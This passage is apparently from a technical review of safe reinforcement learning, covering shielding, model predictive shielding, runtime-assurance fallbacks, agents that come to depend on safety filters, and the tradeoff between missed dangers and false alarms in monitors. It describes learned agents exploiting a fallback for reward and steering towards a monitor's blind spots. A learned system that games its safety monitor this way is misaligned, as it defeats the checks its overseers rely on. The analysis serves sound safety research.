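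Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car driving round a block, and the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. Each shield for the grids and the car took two seconds or less to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation without changing the score, but it read the submarine's depth, oxygen and divers directly from the game's simulator.

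In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) points out that a robot in an unfamiliar place needs the position of every obstacle in its state, and that the computation needed to check all states in advance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. He proposes checking only the state the robot is about to enter.

### Model predictive shielding, step by step

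Bastani assumes that the plant's dynamics are known and deterministic. He also assumes accurate perception, since a delayed observation would start the simulation from the wrong state. The designers supply a backup policy and its terminal set, which he calls the invariant set. At every step, the shield does the following:

1. It takes the action that the learned policy proposes and simulates the next state, x′.
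2. From x′ it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated path enters the invariant set without first reaching an unsafe state, x′ is recoverable and the plant carries out the learned policy's action.
4. If the path reaches an unsafe state, or the N steps run out, the plant carries out the backup policy's action instead.

The theorem guarantees that the shielded agent is safe at every step if all permitted start states lie in the invariant set. Every state in that set is recoverable, so the proof is the same induction used for the plain Simplex design. That induction works from any recoverable start state, so the theorem's assumption is stricter than necessary.

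The check takes time proportional to N, and, as in Black-Box Simplex, the shield can count a late check as a failed one.

Bastani builds the backup policy from two parts. An equilibrium policy holds the robot at a point where it can safely stay, such as standing upright. A recovery policy brings the robot to such a point, and designers can train it by reinforcement learning without proving anything about it. If the recovery policy is bad, its simulated paths fail to reach the invariant set and the shield approves fewer actions, which slows the robot but doesn't make it unsafe as long as the simulation is accurate.

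He tested this on a cart-pole, a cart that must move to the right while balancing a pole. Without the recovery policy, the agent stayed safe but barely moved, because it could never leave the invariant set. With it, the agent stayed safe and travelled further. The unshielded policy was also safe in runs of 200 steps, the length on which Bastani trained it, and it travelled furthest. When he extended the runs to 1,000 steps, its safety probability fell almost to zero, while the shielded agent remained fully safe. Even here, the guarantee is not quite formal, because Bastani computed the invariant set from a polynomial approximation of the cart-pole's equations, and he notes that the theory does not strictly cover such approximations.

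### When the dynamics are random

Simulating the backup controller once is not enough if wind or friction disturbs the plant at random. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, assume that the model and the distribution of these disturbances are known. Their backup controller plans a path to a resting point and then steers the plant along it.

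The shield simulates the backup policy many times with different random disturbances. For each of the T + 1 time steps, it computes a box that contains every simulated deviation from the planned path. It accepts a state if the planned path, widened by these boxes, stays inside the constraint set and ends inside the invariant set.

With enough simulations, each box contains the true state with probability at least 1 − ε. The backup fails only if the state is outside at least one of the T + 1 boxes, so the backup succeeds with probability at least 1 − (T + 1)ε. For a horizon of T = 50 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 1 − 51 × 0.0001 = 0.9949.

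That figure is for one takeover from one state. The guaranteed probability that every takeover succeeds falls to 0.9949¹⁰⁰, or about 60%, over 100 takeovers, and to 0.6% over 1,000. The true odds may be much better, because the bound is conservative, but the theorem does not prove that. Li and Bastani say that their guarantee does not cover an endless run, and that no stronger one is possible under their assumptions, since any step might bring a very large disturbance.

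The boxes can also be wrong, because they come from a finite sample. Each box fails to meet its guarantee with probability at most δ, and the theorem bounds the probability of losing the certificate at any one decision by 2(T + 1)δ, which is 102δ here. With δ = 0.01 the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. Reducing δ to 10⁻¹⁰ brings the risk over an hour of ten decisions per second below one in a thousand, and the shield needs only about a fifth more simulations.

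Li and Bastani's formula requires many simulations when ε is small: about 10 billion for a plant with four state variables, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01. The formula is loose. For a box that fits tightly around its samples, (2n/ε) ln(2n/δ) simulations are enough for n variables by a standard argument, or about 535,000 in this case. Li and Bastani used 1,500 simulations in their experiments. By their formula, that supports an ε of about 0.16, which is too large to give any guarantee across 51 boxes.

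They also computed the boxes once, from a fixed state, and reused them elsewhere. They acknowledge that their shortcuts break the guarantee, so their results are only experimental evidence. On a cart-pole and two simulated particles that had to avoid obstacles, the robust shield kept every run safe, while the learned policy alone was often unsafe and the non-random version of the shield helped only slightly. In the hardest task, the probability of reaching the goal dropped by about 20%. Each experiment had 150 runs, so even with no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 2%.

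### A backup that also pursues the goal

A backup policy that only stops the robot may stop it in the same place repeatedly, like the hallway robot that kept retreating to its side pocket. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) keeps Bastani's check but changes what happens when an action fails it. A planner searches a few steps ahead for the sequence of actions that earns the most reward, using the learned policy's estimate of future reward beyond those steps. The original backup policy must be able to recover from every state along the way. If the planner finds a plan, the agent takes its first action. Otherwise, the original backup acts.

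Safety still depends on the original backup policy, which the designers must supply along with a perfect deterministic model. The planner helps the agent move towards its goal. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited search, the reward lost during recovery shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where n is the planning horizon and the discount factor γ is the weight given to reward one step later. With a typical γ of 0.99 and their five-step horizon, γⁿ is still 0.95, so the theorem explains little of the improvement in their tests.

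The experiments covered 13 benchmarks with five random seeds each. In the eight harder ones, an agent had to get past moving obstacles or through openings in rotating walls. The table gives the results for an agent that can accelerate in any direction. Return is the total reward in an episode, and a shield call is a step at which the shield overrode the learned policy.

| Task | Calls per episode, original | Calls per episode, dynamic | Return, original | Return, dynamic |
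|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| One rotating wall | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two rotating walls | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two thicker rotating walls | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |

For a two-wheeled robot with less freedom of movement, the gain was smaller on moving obstacles (105.2 calls instead of 144.9, and a return of 7.4 instead of 6.3). In the paper's table, the dynamic version averages 21 calls per episode over all eight tasks and the original averages 90, which matches the 76% reduction that Banerjee and colleagues claim. Their text gives these averages as 24.7 and 124.1.

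The other agents in the comparison had no shield and learned from penalties for violations. One of these agents, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), still committed 12.1 violations per episode in the two-wheeled robot's hardest task. None of the unshielded agents earned a positive return on any of the eight tasks, because they learned to avoid the goal along with the obstacles. The dynamic shield's planning code, which was unoptimised, single-threaded Python, took about 0.4 seconds per step when the shield was active. This is far longer than the 50 or 100 ms between decisions in the robot and car simulations described earlier.

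### Learning the model while the backup stands guard

All the shields described so far require a model before training starts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a shield that learns its model from the agent's own experience. The model is a Gaussian process, a regression method that returns a range with each prediction, and the range is wide where data are scarce. The shield uses the model to simulate the learned policy's action followed by N steps of the backup policy, and computes for each step an ellipsoid that should contain the state with high probability. The shield allows the action if every ellipsoid lies inside the constraint set and the last one lies inside the invariant set.

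The method requires the following in advance:

- a linear backup policy
- an invariant set in which that policy keeps the plant under every disturbance that can occur
- the limits of the disturbances and the size of the sensor noise
- start states that all lie in the invariant set

The proof also assumes that the plant's behaviour is smooth, that the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are correct, and that the true distributions are close enough to bell-shaped. Each decision carries a small permitted risk, and the risks add up over an episode. With a risk of 10⁻⁴ per step and episodes of 1,000 steps, the guaranteed safety probability is 0.90. Designers can cover an endless run by shrinking the permitted risk quickly enough for the sum to stay finite, but the shield then becomes stricter with time. For a total risk of 1%, one such schedule permits a risk of about 6 in a billion at the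 thousandth step.

Goodall and Belardinelli describe the dynamics as unknown, but finding the backup policy and its invariant set takes considerable knowledge of them. The method therefore needs prior knowledge for the backup instead of for the shield's model. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the backup came from a linear approximation of the simulator's own dynamics.

In ten simulated environments, with five runs each, the shielded agent had a safety probability of 1.000 at the end of training. In seven of them, it earned the best or joint best return among the perfectly safe methods. In a task with an awkwardly placed obstacle, it scored 22.9, compared with 20.2 for dynamic model predictive shielding and −1.8 for the original model predictive shielding, although both had the exact dynamics and no disturbances. An unshielded agent that balanced reward against a safety penalty scored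 34.2 there, with a safety probability of zero. Safety reduced the return more in the cart-pole task that rewards movement, where the shielded agent scored 30.7, dynamic shielding 65.1, and CPO 152.0 with a safety probability of 0.980.

Those safety figures describe the trained agent. Goodall and Belardinelli report violations early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data to estimate its uncertainty reliably. In principle, the ellipsoids should be wide when data is scarce, and the shield should keep the backup in control inside its invariant set. But an overconfident model produces ellipsoids that are too narrow, so the shield lets the agent leave the set too soon.

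The opposite failure occurred in Hopper, where the invariant set was so small that the shield intervened at every step and the learned policy never acted. The robot earned a reward of 1,000, the full amount for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the quality of the backup controller and the size of its invariant set, and suggest that complex systems may need learned backups.

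### Learning the backup together with the task

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains such a backup. A task policy learns to earn reward while a backup policy learns to minimise the probability of ever breaking the safety rule. The rule may refer to the past, such as "surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver". The agent tracks it with a small automaton whose state records how far the sequence has progressed.

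For each proposed action, the shield assesses the probability of a violation if the agent took that action and then followed the backup policy forever. It allows the action if this probability is below a threshold for that step, and the thresholds must add up to no more than the total permitted risk, ε. Goodall and Belardinelli use no separate terminal set and instead assume that any danger above the threshold would become apparent within some finite number of steps, H.

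Their framework has three modes:

- In the exact mode, the designers supply every transition probability. A program computes the safest possible backup policy before training starts, and the guarantee holds from the first step.
- In the model-based mode, the agent estimates the probabilities by counting what happened after each action.
- In the model-free mode, the agent learns the probability of a violation directly, without a model.

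The first theorem guarantees that the rule holds with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that the backup policy meets this limit from every start state and that the shield can compute the risks correctly. The backup need not be optimal, but a better one lets the shield approve more actions.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact mode with ProbShield, an earlier shield that also needs all the probabilities:

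| Task | Required safety | RECREG safety | RECREG return | ProbShield safety | ProbShield return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | −21.4 | 0.990 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 0.978 | 0.93 |
| Coloured bombs | 0.99 | 0.997 | 26.3 | 0.985 | 19.0 |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.966 |

RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield in every task. It fell short of the required safety only in media streaming, and that shortfall is within the measurement error of ±0.009, as is ProbShield's in the bomb task. RECREG also reached the required safety in almost all of a wider set of small environments, and most of the exceptions were among the larger ones. Those figures are averages of ten runs over the last 100 episodes of training.

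For Seaquest, a neural network learned a model of the game from experience. RECREG earned more reward than the other safety methods under both rules tested and kept the violation rate low. Good play mostly follows one of the rules anyway, so an agent with no safety constraint also rarely broke it.

### What protects the agent before the backup is good

The table sets out what the designers must supply in each case.

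| Method | Knowledge of the plant | Backup policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety game (Alshiekh and colleagues) | Finite abstraction that covers all real behaviour | None; the winning region supplies safe actions |
| Model predictive shielding (Bastani) | Exact deterministic model | Proven equilibrium policy; recovery policy may be learned |
| Robust version (Li and Bastani) | Model and distribution of disturbances | Planner plus a stabilising controller |
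| Dynamic version (Banerjee and colleagues) | Exact deterministic model | Existing backup policy, which the planner supplements |
| Gaussian-process shield (Goodall and Belardinelli) | Limits on disturbances and noise; the rest learned | Linear policy with its invariant set |
| RECREG, exact mode | All transition probabilities | Computed before training |
| RECREG, model-based and model-free modes | The value of H; the rest learned | Learned together with the task |

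Hopper and the immobile cart-pole are good examples of why learned backups are useful. A weak fallback, even a well-proven one, can leave the agent with almost no actions it is allowed to take. For some plants, nobody has a proven fallback.

The case is much weaker at the start of training. Suppose an agent in the model-free mode drives the car towards the wall for the first time. If its risk estimates start at zero, the shield approves every action, because the agent has never seen a crash. If they start at one, the shield rejects every action and hands over to a backup policy that has never learned to brake. The theorem excludes this situation by assuming a backup that is already safe from the start states.

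More data eventually removes the problem, but collecting it is dangerous. In the model-based mode, the guarantee requires the agent to have tried every action in every state about (H/ε′)² × S × log(AS/δ) times, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ε′ is a tolerance below the step's risk threshold, and δ is the allowed probability of error. For 100 states, 4 actions, H = 10 and both ε′ and δ at 0.01, that is roughly a billion trials per state-action pair, up to a constant factor. These trials include actions that a working shield would block, such as accelerating towards the wall from 10 m away. An agent may behave well after far fewer trials, as RECREG did in the small environments, but the guarantee does not then apply.

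The agent with the Gaussian-process shield violated the rule early, despite having a proven backup, because the shield's model was still poor. At that stage, RECREG's agents in the model-based and model-free modes have neither a proven backup nor a good model. Their safety scores come from the last 100 episodes, so they don't cover the first 100.

Alshiekh and colleagues wrote that an agent can explore without ever reaching a bad state only if it has outside knowledge. Bastani's design shows that a little such knowledge may be enough. A small invariant set with a proven policy protects the agent from the first step, and a learned recovery policy then extends the range in which the agent may act. The rollout check rejects the recovery policy wherever it fails, but the check needs an accurate model, a requirement the model-free mode is meant to avoid.

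Designers can also let the early violations happen in a simulator, where a crash only requires a restart. The experiments in all six papers took place in simulators. A backup trained this way is already competent when it is first used on the real plant, but its guarantee then depends on how closely the simulator's transition probabilities match the plant's.

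## How learned controllers change when a fallback protects them in training

A shield keeps a learning agent out of danger, but it also changes the experience the agent learns from. Suppose the car is 34 m from the wall at 20 m/s and the learned policy proposes to accelerate. The shield rejects the proposal and the fallback stops the car. If the training data pair the proposed action with this outcome, the agent learns that accelerating in this situation leads to a safe stop. The agent receives no penalty, so training does not teach it to avoid the mistake.

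The agent may also come to rely on the correction, because the learning algorithm treats the fallback as part of the environment. If the task rewards reaching the wall quickly, the best policy under the shield may be to drive at full speed and leave the braking to the fallback, a policy that crashes without the shield.

According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), a shielded agent learns to avoid the actions that the shield would block. But experiments that switch the shield off show that this depends on how designers set up the training.

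### An ablation study of 880 agents

An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained agents with and without runtime assurance, then tested every agent with it on and off. They call an agent dependent if its reward and success rate drop significantly when runtime assurance is off.

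The experiments used three simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to keep a pendulum within one radian (57°) of upright for 200 steps. In the other two, a spacecraft had to dock with another, in two dimensions in one task and three in the other. It started 100 to 150 m away and had to come within 20 m at no more than 0.2 m/s, under a speed limit that fell as it approached. Breaking the speed limit reduced the reward but did not end the episode.

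The study compared two learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns from actions that its current policy has just chosen, while soft actor-critic (SAC) also learns from older experience and favours actions it has seldom tried. For docking, the study compared four types of protection. The monitor either used a predefined safe set (explicit) or simulated the fallback from each state (implicit). It then either switched to the fallback, as in Simplex, or made the smallest correction that satisfied a barrier condition. For the pendulum, the study used only implicit Simplex.

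Some agents trained without protection, some with a penalty for breaking the safety rule and some without. Others trained with protection and no penalty, protection and a penalty for each intervention, or protection and training data that recorded the executed action instead of the proposed one. The experiment used ten random seeds for each of the 88 combinations, and each agent attempted its task 100 times after training.

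The pendulum agents hardly needed protection. With it off, the PPO agents kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps, except those whose training data recorded the executed action. The table shows the results for PPO on two-dimensional docking. Its first two rows cover agents trained without protection, which Hamilton and colleagues tested both with and without implicit Simplex.

| Training | Docked, protection on | Docked, protection off | Interventions per episode, on | Violations per episode, off |
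|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 191 | 144 |
| No protection, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Implicit Simplex, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 137 | 148 |
| Implicit Simplex, penalty | 73% | 46% | 108 | 148 |
| Implicit Simplex, executed action recorded | 2% | 0% | 456 | 90 |
| Explicit Simplex, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Explicit Simplex, penalty | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
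| Explicit barrier correction, no penalty | 96% | 23% | 288 | 127 |
| Explicit barrier correction, penalty | 93% | 80% | 199 | 153 |

Agents trained without a penalty under implicit Simplex or barrier correction showed the clearest dependence on that protection. They docked in over 90% of tests with it and in 34% and 23% without it.

The agents that trained under explicit Simplex without a penalty docked about equally often with the protection on or off, but they were evidently unsafe in both conditions. With the protection off, they broke the speed limit on 155 of the 230 steps in an average episode. With it on, their average reward was −22.5, and only the deduction for speeding is large enough to produce that, so the protection had evidently let them speed during training too. A test that looks for a drop in performance when the protection is removed cannot detect this problem.

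With the protection off, agents that had trained with protection and no penalty broke the limit about as often as agents that had trained with neither, so they had not learned the rule from training with protection. Agents that had trained with a penalty and no protection did learn it, and broke the limit about once per episode.

Penalising interventions worked only in some configurations. The penalised agents barely needed the protection under explicit Simplex, or under implicit Simplex in three-dimensional docking. In two-dimensional docking under implicit Simplex, they still triggered 108 interventions per episode, perhaps partly because the penalty was small. Each intervention reduced the reward by 0.001, so 108 reduced it by about 0.1, while docking earned 1 and every step over the speed limit reduced the reward by at least 0.1. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's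 size to future work.

The success rates are noisy, even with ten seeds. The study trained a new set of ten unprotected agents for each of the four types of protection, so four groups had the same training. Without a penalty, these groups docked in 20%, 27%, 37% and 47% of tests. Their violations were much more consistent, at 126 to 144 per episode. Small differences in docking success therefore mean little, but the drops from over 90% to 34% and 23% are too large to dismiss.

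Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with runtime assurance "always runs the risk of forming dependence", and that whether an agent becomes dependent varies with the random seed. They found dependence more often with PPO than with SAC. That comparison is weak, because the SAC agents docked in at most 6% of the two-dimensional tests, and the designers had chosen the reward values with PPO in mind.

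The most reliable configuration overall was a penalty for violations with no protection. Where exploration has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend protection with a penalty for interventions, preferably under explicit Simplex. They think Simplex works better than barrier correction because it intervenes only at the last moment, so the agent gathers more varied experience. The extreme case was implicit barrier correction in three dimensions, which intervened at practically every step, much as the shield did with Hopper. The agents trained with it docked in only 3% of tests.

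### What the training data record

Recording the proposed action attributes the fallback's result to a dangerous command. Recording the executed action instead makes the data accurate but omits the command that the monitor rejected. The car's data then contain braking at 34 m followed by a safe stop, but nothing to show that accelerating there would have been a mistake.

PPO has a further difficulty with executed actions because it updates the policy by comparing how likely each recorded action is under the new and old versions. The fallback's command may be one the policy would almost never have chosen. On the pendulum, PPO agents trained on executed actions fell after about 65 steps on average once the protection was off. Hamilton and colleagues attribute these failures to too little exploration near the boundary. SAC can learn from actions its policy did not choose, and it lasted the full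 200 steps. The Neural Simplex Architecture, which Hamilton and colleagues left for later work, also records an estimated outcome for the rejected action.

### SAILR

A penalty of 0.001 is easy to outweigh. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) penalize each intervention much more heavily. Their algorithm, SAILR, treats an intervention as the end of the episode. The fallback takes over the real plant and brings it to safety, but the learning algorithm receives a reward of −1 and no further rewards or data from the rescue, so it cannot learn to exploit the fallback.

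If each step can earn a reward of up to 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, discounted future rewards can add up to 100. An intervention early in an episode can therefore reduce the agent's total reward by about 100, in addition to the penalty of 1.

For each action the agent proposes, SAILR estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and the backup policy then takes over. It subtracts the risk of switching to the backup immediately, and intervenes if the difference exceeds a threshold η. SAILR therefore lets the agent act when switching to the backup immediately would be no safer.

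The guarantee covers the learned policy running alone, without the fallback. Its probability of a violation, which gives later violations less weight, is at most

(estimated risk of the backup from the start) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε.

Here σ is the amount by which the risk estimates may be too optimistic from one step to the next, and ε is how far the policy's total reward falls short of the best possible in the modified task. Wagener and colleagues also show that the policy's reward falls short of any other policy's by at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε, where P is the probability that the other policy would trigger an intervention.

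With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the bound on the violation probability. The shortfall ε matters even more, because it is measured on a scale where the total reward can reach 100. A policy that earns 99 when 100 is possible has ε = 1, which makes the bound uninformative. Standard learning algorithms for neural networks don't report ε, so the theorem gives a reason to expect their policies to be safe but can't certify a particular one.

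The guarantee also requires that wherever the monitor would override an action, the agent has another action that the monitor would allow. This holds if the backup uses the agent's own actions, because the agent could do what the backup would do. It may not hold for a kill switch or another backup that acts outside the agent's action space, so Wagener and colleagues assume it for every state the agent can reach.

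Suppose the agent can brake at only 3 m/s², while the backup is an emergency brake that delivers 6 m/s². The car is 34 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. If the agent brakes as hard as it can for a tenth of a second, the car will be 32.0 m from the wall at 19.7 m/s, and the emergency brake will need 32.3 m to stop it. The monitor must therefore override any action the agent could take in the initial state. The best policy in the modified task may still bring the car to that state if the reward it collects on the way outweighs the penalty, even though the car would hit the wall without the emergency brake.

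A policy that is always safe in training under a fallback's protection may still be unsafe on its own. In one test, a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, had to keep one of its links within a range of heights. One intervention rule checked only the predicted height after the next action. With this rule in place, the robot stayed within the range throughout training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably left the robot in states where every action was blocked. Rules that planned several steps ahead produced policies that were safe with and without the protection.

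### Removing the filter on purpose

Some designers want to remove the protection once training ends. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CBF-RL* that a filter is hard to run on humanoid robots, which have limited computing power and noisy estimates of their own state. They trained agents to cross a simulated two-dimensional space with obstacles. Some agents trained with a control barrier function as the filter, some with a penalty for unsafe proposals, some with both, and some with neither. The penalty grew with the distance between the proposed velocity and the filter's corrected velocity.

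In 1,000 random test environments, agents trained with the filter alone reached the goal 98.8% of the time with the filter running and 38.7% without it. Agents trained with neither succeeded 51.4% of the time, so training with the filter left agents worse at the task once it was removed. The filter prevented collisions, and a likely reason for the gap is that its agents seldom or never received the reward's collision penalty.

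Controllers trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded 99.0% of the time with the filter on and 92.7% with it removed. Those trained with the penalty alone succeeded 91.9% of the time without the filter, too close to 92.7% to distinguish in a test of this size. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion, the gap widened to 91.7% for both against 87.6% for the penalty alone. Most of the benefit that remained after the filter was removed came from the penalty, and the filter mainly made training safer and faster. A humanoid robot trained with both also avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter.

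The 2025 survey suggests shielding an agent early in training and gradually lifting the shield as the agent's own policy becomes safe. The half-cheetah example shows that designers cannot use violations under the shield to judge whether the policy is safe. They need to test the agent without the shield, in a simulator where failures are harmless, or at least count how often the shield still intervenes.

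### Keeping the shield forever

An agent's dependence on its safety filter may not matter if the filter always stays in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) recommends training and deploying an agent with the same filter, and proves that this need not reduce performance. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the plant inside the viability kernel. Such a filter makes every policy safe and doesn't alter policies that are already safe, so the best filtered policy performs as well as the best safe policy.

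In practice, the filters are approximations, because the exact computation does not scale beyond about six continuous state variables. Oh and colleagues used a benchmark with more than 40 observed quantities, in which a simulated car must stay inside a walled area, so they trained neural networks to estimate the safe set and the fallback. Agents whose filter relied on the estimate alone committed some violations, but fewer than unfiltered agents. When the filter also simulated the fallback until the car stopped, there were no violations in five runs on each of two tasks. The filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones.

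Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend the theorem to two competing robots, provided both filters are perfect and the opponent also takes only safe actions. Their policies adapt to the filter during training, with no penalty when it intervenes, and the same filter stays on after training. In a simulated game where four-legged robots race past each other to a touchdown line, these policies won more often than eight alternatives.

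If all six assumptions of the safety argument hold, a learned controller's dependence on the fallback is harmless, because the induction covers even a controller that proposes a crash at every step. This conclusion relies most directly on the fourth assumption, that the switch takes effect, because an installed filter's commands can still fail to reach the actuators. It also relies on the second, third and fifth assumptions, which are an accurate state, a timely switch and a working fallback.

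A dependent agent relies on these assumptions far more often. Suppose each intervention fails independently with a probability of one in 10,000. The protection would then fail in about 1.4% of episodes for the docking agent that triggered 137 interventions per episode, compared with about 0.01% for the agent that triggered 1.1. The dependent agent also has no safe behaviour of its own to limit the damage when the protection fails.

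With a perfect filter, this extra exposure is unnecessary. The filtered actions themselves form a policy, and if the agent proposed them directly, the filter would never intervene and the reward would be the same. Penalising interventions therefore does not lower the best reward the agent can reach, although it may slow learning. This argument does not apply to a kill switch, because the agent cannot copy its action.

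## Monitors that miss danger or raise false alarms

A learned controller that relies on the fallback needs the monitor to be right at every intervention, and the monitor depends on its sensors. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, a paper on learned control of mobile networks, Al-Eryani (2026) finds that published versions of the safety guarantee assume the monitor has either the plant's true state or an estimate with a bounded, random error. Real monitors always work from estimates, so the second assumption matters more in practice.

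### Moving the trigger inward

If the estimate can be wrong by up to e, the monitor must check every state within e of it and reject a command that would take any of those states out of the recoverable set. The induction still works because the true state is among those the monitor checked. In effect, the recoverable set shrinks by e on every side.

For the car, e is the error in the measured distance to the wall. Braking from 20 m/s takes 33.3 m, so if the error can be up to 3 m, the monitor must keep the measured distance above 36.3 m. The table compares the two triggers for a monitor that acts every 0.1 s, during which the car travels 2 m. The original trigger starts braking at a reading of 34 m and the corrected one at 38 m.

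| Measured distance | Original trigger | Trigger with a 3 m margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m too long | Brakes at 31 m, hits the wall at 5.3 m/s | Brakes at 35 m, stops 1.7 m short |
| Correct | Brakes at 34 m, stops 0.7 m short | Brakes at 38 m, stops 4.7 m short |
| 3 m too short | Brakes at 37 m, stops 3.7 m short | Brakes at 41 m, stops 7.7 m short |

The margin prevents the crash, but in the last row the car brakes 6 m earlier than it needed to. Errors in speed require a larger margin. If the true speed could be 21 m/s when the monitor reads 20, the stopping distance could be 36.8 m, so an error of 1 m/s adds 3.4 m to the margin. Uncertainty about position also increased the margin for the racing car of Musau and colleagues, whose monitor left the fallback in charge almost all the time.

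The fallback may rely on the same estimate as the monitor. Full braking needs no measurements, but the trolley's fallback computes its acceleration, −x − 2v, from the estimated position and speed. If these are off by up to e₁ and e₂, the acceleration is off by up to e₁ + 2e₂. The region V ≤ 2 is provably forward invariant as long as that sum is below about 0.54. Errors of 5 cm and 5 cm/s give 0.15, so the region remains invariant. Errors of 20 cm and 20 cm/s give 0.6, and the proof no longer applies.

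A milder response can avoid some of the needless stops. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a monitor with three commands (normal, slow and halt) for a learned component that operates on a runway. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the monitor time to reduce its uncertainty before deciding whether to halt. A car that slows from 20 to 10 m/s can stop in 8.3 m, so even with the 3 m margin the monitor can wait until 11.3 m to command a halt.

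### Miss rates and false-alarm rates

Many sensors have no maximum error, though larger errors are rarer, so any margin leaves some chance of missing a danger. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) covers monitors for language models, but its definitions work for any monitor. It defines false-alarm risk as the probability that the monitor raises an alarm at some step of a safe run, and missed-detection risk as the probability that it raises no alarm during an unsafe run.

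Suppose the error in the car's measured distance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m. The table shows what one check does in two situations. In the first, the command would take the car just past the last point from which it can still stop in time, so the monitor should intervene. In the second, the command would leave 2 m to spare, so the monitor should not intervene.

| Margin | Monitor misses the danger | Monitor intervenes needlessly |
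|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 50% | 2.3% |
| 1 m | 16% | 16% |
| 2 m | 2.3% | 50% |
| 3 m | 0.13% | 84% |
| 4 m | 0.003% | 98% |

Better information improves both columns. If the monitor averages four independent readings, the standard deviation halves, and a 1.5 m margin gives the same miss rate as 3 m did. But the average describes a slightly earlier moment, which adds to the reaction delay. Averaging also doesn't reduce an error that all four readings share, such as one caused by a misaligned sensor.

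Some monitors report a probability instead of a yes or no. *Conservative Safety Monitoring of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, the abstract of a talk at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, describes one that combines formal verification with run-time monitoring and is guaranteed to err on the low side when it estimates the probability of safety. Designers must still choose the probability at which the fallback takes over, so they still have to trade missed danger against false alarms.

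According to Al-Eryani, *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops* (Kaczmarek, 2026) models the monitor as a random sensor with a measured miss rate, false-alarm rate and distribution of detection delays, and uses these to bound the risk of failure over a finite horizon.

An elementary bound, which is not Kaczmarek's own formula, shows how such measurements combine. Over a given period, let D be the expected number of dangers and F the expected number of false alarms. Let m be the fraction of dangers that the monitor misses, l the fraction that it detects too late, and r the probability that a takeover goes wrong even though it came in time. A failure requires a miss, a late detection or a bad takeover, and the probability that at least one of these happens cannot exceed the expected number of them. So

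P(failure) ≤ D(m + l) + (D + F)r.

For example, an hour of operation might contain two dangers and four false alarms. If the monitor misses one danger in 1,000 and detects one in 2,000 too late, and one takeover in 10,000 goes wrong, the bound for that hour is 2 × 0.0015 + 6 × 0.0001 = 0.0036, or 0.36%. Summed over about 280 such hours, the bound exceeds 1.

Now suppose the designers widen the margin. Misses halve, to one in 2,000, but false alarms rise to 40 per hour. The bound becomes 2 × 0.0005 + 42 × 0.0001 = 0.0052, worse than before. Each false alarm triggers a takeover that can go wrong, though false alarms are usually counted only as lost performance. A more cautious trigger therefore makes the system safer only if takeovers are reliable enough.

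The bound holds even if the errors are not independent, but it assumes that the miss rate applies to the dangers the plant actually meets. A learned controller can break that assumption. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the results of actions, notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Similarly, if an agent trains under a monitor with a blind spot and earns more reward there, it may visit the blind spot far more often than random tests would, and the miss rate measured in those tests will be too low. Deliberate interference is worse. Al-Eryani proves that if somebody corrupts enough of the measurements, every monitor that relies on them must give up either safety or availability, meaning the complex controller's freedom to keep running while it is safe.

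### Dangers out of view

A monitor with perfect sensors can still miss a danger hidden behind an object. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s past a parked lorry, and a cyclist who can ride at up to 5 m/s may be behind it. The car takes 3.3 seconds to stop, and the cyclist could cover 16.7 m in that time. If the cyclist appears closer to the car's path than that, full braking may not be enough. At 10 m/s the car stops in half the time, and the distance falls to 8.3 m. The car therefore has to slow down before its sensors can detect a cyclist.

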